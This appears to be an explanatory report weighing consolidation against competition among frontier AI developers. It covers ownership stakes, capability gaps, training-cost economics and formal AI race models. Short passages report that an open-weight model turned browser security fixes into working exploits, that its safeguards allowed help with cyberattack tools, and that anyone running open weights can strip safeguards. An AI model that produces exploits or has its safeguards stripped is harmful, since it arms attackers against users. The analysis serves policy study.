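# Consolidation or competition among frontier AI developers: which better serves governance and openness

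## What the dispute is about and who the developers are

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can handle a wide variety of tasks. Roughly ten companies train such models at the frontier in December 2026, almost all of them American or Chinese. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves worry about the harm these models could do if people misused them or lost control of them. The dispute is over whether a few rich developers or a larger number of competing ones would handle these risks better, and which arrangement would let the public see more.

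Suppose two of the leading developers, say OpenAI and Anthropic, merged. The merged company might test its models better than the two did separately, release them later, or publish more. Any one of these could happen without the others, so it helps to keep the terms separate.

A developer's governance methods are the rules, tests, audits and decision rights it uses to limit the risks of its models. Many developers describe theirs in a safety framework, a published document that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and says what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most such measures were still voluntary. Release caution is the willingness to delay, restrict or cancel a release because of risk. A developer that finds a danger in testing and releases the product anyway has very little release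 caution, even if its governance methods are elaborate. Openness is how much outsiders can get and see, including what the developer publishes. Consolidation means fewer independent developers, whether they merge, buy one another, drop out or come to depend on a common investor.

### Three kinds of openness

Outsiders who ask for openness want different things from a developer. Some want the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a model as open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. A model is closed-weight if its weights stay private and people can reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. Other outsiders want the research, so that they can learn how the developer built the model, and still others want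 disclosure about training, testing and incidents.

A developer can provide one of these and withhold another. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, but in autumn 2026 it began disclosing more by working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who get employee-like access inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law requiring other developers to do the same. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattack tools and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable American models. Access to the weights would not have revealed this without testing.

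Open weights also conflict with cautious release, since nobody can recall them. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however good those are. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model that did this could restrict it the same day.

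### The developers and their owners

On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest public model on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between it and the best Chinese model. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is the fifth American developer.

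Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the preliminary filing projected this share would carry 50.1% of the votes. Before the listing, the investment firm InterCapital wrote that a five-member trust also has the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board.

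OpenAI is still private, though its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027 (Reuters, 2026). A nonprofit foundation controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI put the foundation's stake at over $180 billion in spring 2026, when investors valued the whole company at $852 billion, so the foundation holds only about a fifth of the shares. Microsoft held 27% in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), before a large new round of investment.

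Google and Meta develop their models in-house and fund them from much larger businesses. SpaceX got its models by absorbing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk controls about 82% of SpaceX's votes, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026).

The Chinese developers include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Most of them publish the weights of their best models (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*, late 2026), but Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own interface. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some American developers have also published weights, including OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and the start-up Thinking Machines for Inkling in July 2026 (Tunguz, 2026).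 Even so, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report of 20 November that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative competitive with the Chinese models on price and performance.

### How far apart they are

Researchers usually measure the gap between developers in months. A six-month gap means the trailing model scores today what the leading model scored six months ago.

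The gap between the American developers is often too small to measure. Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into one score. In its May table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margins of error overlap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had 152. By late November, Anthropic had taken the lead.

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which are mostly Chinese, is larger, and estimates of it vary. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose work HeadTopics (2026) summarised in December, found open-weight models two to six months behind at release.

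| Date | Who measured | What they measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
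| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | General capability, on day of release | 2 to 6 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Raschka used an early version of the Artificial Analysis index throughout so that he could compare models across two and a half years. Artificial Analysis has since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and on the new version Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on 27 November, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Business Times (2026) reported in October that Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, had used a different set of tests, LiveBench, and found the best Chinese model just 3% behind the best American one. The cyber figures probably matter most for release caution, because developers might hold a model back over its cyber capability. The two cyber measurements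 roughly agree on a gap of about half a year.

The gap may soon widen because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have got better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reported estimates of up to nine months.

### Number, wealth and control

People who argue about consolidation tend to conflate the number of developers, how much money each has, and who controls them, though these can change independently.

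China has many developers, and they have little money. Lea counted more than 1,100 Chinese language models in October 2026, described a "brutal price war" among their makers and thought the industry might make no profit until 2030. American developers are rich even though they have rivals. OpenAI completed a $122 billion investment round in spring 2026, which Bloomberg (2026) called its largest by far, and Anthropic's listing in November was set to raise $81.3 billion. Both face at least two other American companies with models nearly as good as theirs. So a developer can be rich without being one of very few, and reducing the number of developers would not automatically make the remaining ones richer.

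Ownership can change while the number of developers stays the same. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of Grok, at a value of $250 billion according to UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger* (2026). Grok still had one developer after the deal, and control changed less than the deal's size suggests because Musk ran both companies. The merger that SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla have been considering since October would also leave the number of developers unchanged.

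Shared investors are the biggest complication. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, agreed in the same spring round to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it on condition that OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in both companies. These investments don't merge the companies, and Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no vote, but votes are only one source of influence. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of companies that also sell competing models. Lichtenberg quotes Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission,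 as saying the stakes show "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. If consolidation includes dependence on a common investor, some of it has already happened, and counting developers would not reveal it.

### The two positions

The first argument for competition is that it can spread safety practices. Developers compete for staff, customers and good press as well as for the best model, so a safety practice that wins any of these gives the others a reason to copy it. Amodei calls this a race to the top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety work because others might, and that a safety-minded company at the front speeds up the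 whole field. He also has a stake in the argument, since Anthropic gains staff and customers from its reputation for safety. The 12 safety frameworks of 2025 fit his account, but pressure from governments would explain them equally well.

The case for competition is also about preventing concentrated power. When OpenAI announced its preliminary filing for a listing in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI should be spread widely and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Altman runs one of those companies, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. With several developers, no single board decides what the most capable systems may do, and a regulator can check one company's account of a risk against another's.

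The case for consolidation starts with the cost of frontier training, which few companies can now pay. In 2025 the blogger tmychow argued in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that if larger training runs keep paying off, only a few of the developers that investors were backing would survive. The essay is about investment returns and doesn't discuss safety, so anyone using it to argue for consolidation has to add that a developer with money to spare can afford safety staff and long tests, and that one with no rival close behind loses little by waiting.

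Based on the measured gaps, Google would still be close behind if OpenAI and Anthropic merged, so the merged company could wait only as long as its lead over Google lasted. American developers could use their lead of about six months over the open-weight models only if they all slowed down together.

It is also unclear that a developer with a lead would use it to be more cautious. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington in autumn 2026 how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". These conversations were about countries, so they apply only loosely to companies, but they bear on the consolidation case's assumption that a developer with time to spare would use it for safety.

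## What training costs do to the number of developers

A developer pays to train a frontier model before earning anything from it. People who expect consolidation think this cost will grow until only one or two companies can afford it. People who expect competition point out how cheaply other companies catch up a few months later.

### Paying before selling

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. The largest is pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. Both are fixed costs, which stay the same however many people use the model. The third part is the computing power needed to run the model, which grows with use.

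In 2023 the fixed cost of training a frontier model was large, but a well-funded start-up could afford it. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). That total includes running Claude for customers, so it overstates what Anthropic pays for training. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, based on a leaked statement that the Financial Times verified.

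Most of this money goes into chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so almost nine-tenths of its cost over five years comes before it opens. Developers that rent their computing power still have to commit early. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic usually books 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its bookings it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A newcomer without long contracts would probably pay those prices for all its computing power.

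*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the commitments in Anthropic's November filing came to about $895 billion, and that the company expects to pay about $448 billion of this before the end of 2030. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Up to $120.5 billion of the commitments are to SpaceX's AI unit, a direct competitor.

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft, which build the data centres, spent $230 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Their capital spending over the first nine months of the year equalled 2.3% of American GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025, and analysts expect it to pass $1 trillion in 2027. All but Microsoft now spend more on capital than their operations bring in.

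The cost per use is low compared with training costs, but higher than for ordinary software, where it is close to zero. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter.

### How many developers a market can support

A textbook calculation connects these costs to the number of firms. Suppose *n* identical developers sell similar models. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount they sell, and each use costs *c* to serve. If each developer picks its own output and takes the others' as given, each sells (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)) and makes a margin of (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) on each sale. Multiplying the two gives each developer's earnings before fixed costs:

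S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

*S* is the size of the market. The square appears because an extra rival both takes some of each developer's sales and lowers the price of the rest.

When n developers compete, each earns S/(n + 1)². Newcomers keep entering as long as those earnings exceed the fixed cost *F*, so entry stops when n = √(S/F) − 1.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Developers n | Fixed costs of all developers together |
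| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 400 | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 9 | 225 |

When the fixed cost rises from 4 to 25, the number of developers falls from nine to three. If the market then grows in the same proportion, it can support nine again. So rising training costs reduce the number of developers only if they grow faster than the market.

Korinek and Vipra reasoned the same way in 2024 and could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. So far revenue has kept up with costs. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, while its spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic took some of that revenue from rivals, but Understanding AI concludes that revenue has also grown faster than investment across the industry.

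The number of frontier developers has not grown, at least in the United States, although the entry calculation implies that it should have. Late in 2024 the leading American developers were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Two years later they are the same five, with xAI now part of SpaceX.

### When developers choose how much to spend

A frontier developer chooses how much to spend on training, and it spends more when there is more to win, but the calculation treats *F* as set by the technology. The economist John Sutton worked out the consequences of such choices in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), mainly from food and drink industries in which companies chose how heavily to advertise. Companies had reason to advertise more in a bigger market, so a larger country did not necessarily have room for more brands.

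A simple version of his model shows how the number of firms can stay fixed. *S* now stands for total customer spending, and customers buy whichever AI model gives the most quality for the money. With *n* equally good developers, each earns S/n² before fixed costs. If one developer makes its AI model 1% better than the others, it draws customers from all of them and earns about 2(n − 1)²/n percent more, which is 4.5% with four developers.

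Entry has already pushed each developer's earnings down to its fixed cost, so a 4.5% gain in earnings pays for a 4.5% larger training budget. If 1% more quality takes a smaller increase than that, every developer raises its budget, they start losing money and one drops out. If it takes a larger increase, developers cut their budgets and leave room for a newcomer. The number of developers settles where the gain and the cost match, which doesn't depend on market size, *S*. With a cost of 4.5%, markets of 400 and 2,500 both support four developers, but each developer spends 25 in the smaller market and about 156 in the larger one.

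The model also implies that the market can support more developers when quality is more expensive. If raising quality by 1% raises costs by 6.4% instead of 4.5%, the market supports five developers, because companies stop outspending each other sooner and more of them can afford to compete.

Since late 2024, revenue and budgets have both soared while the same few companies have stayed in front, which looks more like Sutton's model than the entry calculation. Two years is a short record, though, and investors have been covering losses that, under the model, nobody would cover for long.

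Costs can also grow faster than the market, which leads to consolidation under either model. tmychow gives the example of chip manufacturing, where 26 companies could make 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s but only three could make 7-nanometre chips by 2020. In the same essay, written in 2025, tmychow estimated that a training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion, enough to strain even Microsoft. Anthropic alone has since committed more than that through 2030, so investors have so far been more patient than tmychow supposed.

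### The natural-monopoly dispute

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the usual example, since a second line beside the first mostly duplicates it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models also tends toward natural monopoly, because developers that train separate large models for the same tasks duplicate each other's spending. They expected one or a few leading developers, with intense competition among those behind the frontier. They wanted regulators to treat the leaders somewhat like public utilities and hold them to standards on safety and price.

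The paper's first version dates from when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024 the market had changed so much that the paper was rewritten. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes, and some of those models were free to download. The top-ranked model would beat the fourth in only 57.7% of comparisons. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

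Korinek and Vipra still worried about consolidation in the long run, because in many online markets loss-making entrants competed for years before one or a few came to dominate. They also argued that the developer with the best model could pull ahead by using it to build the next one faster, an advantage with no parallel in railways. OpenAI's researchers are trying this, and their spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, October 2026). But no developer had pulled ahead by May 2026, when the leading American ones were still nearly level on Epoch AI's scores.

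Some developers have already stopped competing at the frontier. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024 under a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was a major reason.

Part of the dispute comes from the term "natural monopoly". In the first row of the table, nine developers spend 36 on fixed costs, although a single developer could serve everyone for 4. That market is a natural monopoly on cost alone, yet nine companies survive in it. The duplicated spending is real, but it isn't enough to predict how many developers there will be.

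### Fast followers

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that having the best model costs far more than having one that is nearly as good. They are answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want the government to act before one company dominates. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability some months after the leader, at much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024. V3 was far better than GPT-4, the world's best model in 2023, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million.

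They give two reasons for the low cost. First, training methods improve, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Second, extra computing power improves performance less and less. By their account, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. Even if doubling takes only a hundredfold increase, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach about 70% of the leader's performance.

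Better methods alone don't explain DeepSeek's low training cost. If better methods halve training costs every eight months, a $100 million model costs about $16 million to match 21 months later, and DeepSeek spent a third of that on a better model. After only six months, better methods would save about 40%. Fast followers must therefore save in other ways, for example by learning from what the leaders publish or by training on the leaders' outputs. Critics object that DeepSeek's $5 million figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million.

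Goldstein and Salib make two further arguments. The first is that fixed costs matter only in proportion to the market, and they compare a guess of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. That comparison makes the industry's finances look better than they are, because OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses to research and growth, but a developer has to pay for research on the next model every year to stay at the frontier. Their second argument, that a large user base gives a developer little advantage, is stronger. Developers now improve models mostly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, and user data adds little to that.

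The price of using a model of a given ability is falling even faster than the cost of training one. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, a figure that *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) also quotes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five to ten times a year and attributed about a threefold yearly gain to more efficient algorithms, close to Goldstein and Salib's eight-month halving. Estimates depend heavily on the test. Earlier work that the paper mentions found that the cost of solving problems fell 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only threefold on a harder one. These are mostly prices for running models, so they show how quickly customers get cheap access to the abilities of earlier leading models, but not that a newcomer can afford to train the next one.

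Both sides expect competition behind the frontier but disagree about the frontier itself. Fast followers stop a leader from charging high prices for long, but they also shorten the time a frontier developer has to earn back its training costs, which works like a smaller market. In the last row of the table, if followers take half the market the leaders can earn from, *S* drops to 1,250 and the number of frontier developers falls from nine to six. Cheap imitation could therefore leave many companies in the market but fewer at the frontier.

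How far training costs reduce the number of developers depends on what customers will pay for the best model. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of their AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. Frontier developers still earn far more, with OpenAI and Anthropic together making about ten times as much as China's six leading developers. Nicolas accepts that any single model soon becomes a commodity but argues that developers that keep getting ahead will still make money.

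Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should leave the market alone for now. A few companies at the frontier make enough to pay for new research, and followers soon compete those profits away. They judge the market by price, quality and the speed of innovation. Someone who wants capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety work can catch up could accept all of their economics and still consider that speed a drawback.

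### Who can train a frontier model

Advocates of consolidation often argue that only well-resourced developers can train frontier models, which is close to true in 2026. But those developers need not start out rich, because investors will fund a newcomer they believe in. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though, as Goldstein and Salib point out, Google in 2017 had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing power than any start-up.

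However, those entries happened when a frontier training run cost around $100 million or less, and xAI's happened when the cost was at or near that level. It is much less certain that a company starting today could do the same. Access to chips would not necessarily stop it, since Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But a newcomer would need the money to reserve that capacity years ahead and the staff to use it. Korinek and Vipra note that skilled researchers prefer to work where the computing power already is, so newcomers must pay extra to hire them.

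Even if the claim is right, it supports a weaker conclusion than consolidation, because five American developers can already pay for frontier training. Merging two of them would save one set of training runs, but Sutton's argument suggests the merged company would spend much of the saving on a bigger model to stay ahead of Google.

### Who can do safety research

Safety research does not seem to be limited to rich developers. Anyone with a model's weights can study its internal workings, retrain it, test its safeguards by trying to remove them, and repeat experiments without asking permission. CAISI and Epoch AI produced their findings on Z.ai's models from outside the company. This work gets cheaper every year because the cost of a given level of capability keeps falling.

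Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, so outsiders who depend on them study dangers after the leaders have already created them. Outsiders can prompt a closed model and study its answers, but they can't look inside it. Neither approach gives them access to unreleased models or the records of how those models were trained. For that, they need the kind of access that embedded evaluators get, which a developer of any size can grant. A shortage of talent is a more serious limit on outside research. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004.

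The best argument for size is that much safety work is a fixed cost. A test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon costs about the same to develop whether the model has a million users or a billion, so the larger developer pays less per user. If every developer must pay that cost, the number of developers falls. In the first row of the table, a safety programme that costs 2.25 raises *F* from 4 to 6.25 and cuts the number of developers from nine to seven. Korinek and Vipra expect a similar effect from the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for risk management and documentation may burden smaller companies most. The larger developer has less of an advantage in safety work that grows with use, such as watching for misuse.

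Size no longer limits safety work at the frontier developers, though. One percent of Anthropic's current spending on computing power would be about $400 million a year, nearly as much as its total computing bill in 2023. Any of the five could pay for a large safety programme without merging, and whether it does depends on its priorities and on competitive pressure. Smaller developers can share the cost instead. AISI and CAISI, for example, can build a test once and use it on models from many developers.

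## How rivalry can reduce safety work

All five American frontier developers can afford a large safety programme, but a developer that spends longer on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Suppose every developer wants the whole industry to test new models for three months. If one tests for only a month, it releases first and wins customers, so the others cut their testing too. They end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, with riskier products.

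A price war between companies works the same way, but customers gain from it. When developers cut safety work, customers and bystanders lose along with the companies. Askell and colleagues argued that developers can cooperate on safety more easily if they trust each other, lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by cheating. It also helps if they all gain a lot when cooperation succeeds and all lose a lot when it fails.

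### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ that represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

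A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. When μ is 6, teams usually differ in capability by more than that, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

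Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, which gives the leader's safety level:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

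With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.8. A leader that is at least *e* ahead takes every precaution.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the lead. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the resulting formula for the chance of disaster:

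1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is less than e

When μ is larger than *e*, the formula has an extra term, + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because some leaders are then far enough ahead to be completely safe.

Teams behave differently if they know less. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, they all choose *s* = μ/(*en*), up to 1. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

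| What each team knows | Importance of skill, μ | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 6 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the lower half of the table has two exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know nothing about any team's capability, the race is completely safe with two or five teams. When each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the winner of five is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues thought this would justify splitting up teams only in very specific situations.

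Less enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and everyone's capability known, the chance is 67% at *e* = 1 and 42% at *e* = 0.5. Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The winner then has less to gain over the losers. If developers pledge half of such profits and consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, then by the paper's formula enmity of 0.5 falls in effect to about 0.31, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.64. Bova and colleagues found that developers often gain by joining, and gain more when the race is more dangerous. They also conceded that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

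### What a merger would change

In the version of the model where all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. If the third and fourth teams merge, the risk stays the same unless the merged team is closer to the leader than the second team was, in which case the risk rises. If the top two merge, their lead becomes the gap to the old third team. With five teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, that merger cuts the average chance of disaster from 83% to 67%, assuming the merged team is as capable as the better of the two.

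By the same reasoning, a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 would not have changed the leader's margin over second place, because Google was second on Epoch AI's scores.

Later models give consolidation more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

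Extra money always makes firms move faster. It also makes the race safer when there are few firms, because some of it goes to safety work, but more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. This is probably the best theoretical argument for fewer, richer developers.

Merging developers may pool their resources, but a newcomer usually brings its own. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeps each developer's resources fixed and changes only how many there are. A developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but bears only part of the added danger, and each extra rival gives it another competitor to take the prize from. In Gan's main example, developers go through the period in which AI learns to outperform the best human scientists:

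| Developers | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |
| 3, under a common speed rule | 0.06% | 6% |

These are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three developers would spend 50%. The direction of the effect is more informative. Gan also tried a version where each extra developer adds a fixed amount of danger. In that version, developers can slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose with every developer added, up to five.

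Gan's results also suggest that rivalry can undo part of the benefit of safety work. If all three developers raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because they race harder. If they all published their capability research immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, developers publish late and keep much of their research private.

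### When two developers can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that observe each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing flat out). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is less than 1. While the more capable developer is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both developers' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*, where there is no risk.

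A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race, each developer's profit grows at α − β. Suppose that time is measured in years, α − β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5. Both developers discount future profits at *r* = 0.3 a year, so they value a dollar next year at about 74 cents.

If both pace, profits grow half as fast and there is no risk. Each developer's future profits are then worth this many times its current yearly profit:

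1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time. If *h* is the yearly hazard of a disaster, the future profits are worth

1/(h + r − (α − β)) = 1/(h + 0.1)

Racing is worth 6.7 at *h* = 0.05 and 3.3 at *h* = 0.2. Racing and slowing down are worth the same at *h* = 0.1, a chance of disaster of just under 10% a year. Below that, both developers would rather race. They count only their own lost profits, so the public would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

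Even when pacing is better for both, they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of plans from which neither developer gains by departing alone. With a constant hazard, their conditions are:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the two cannot keep up permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
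- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

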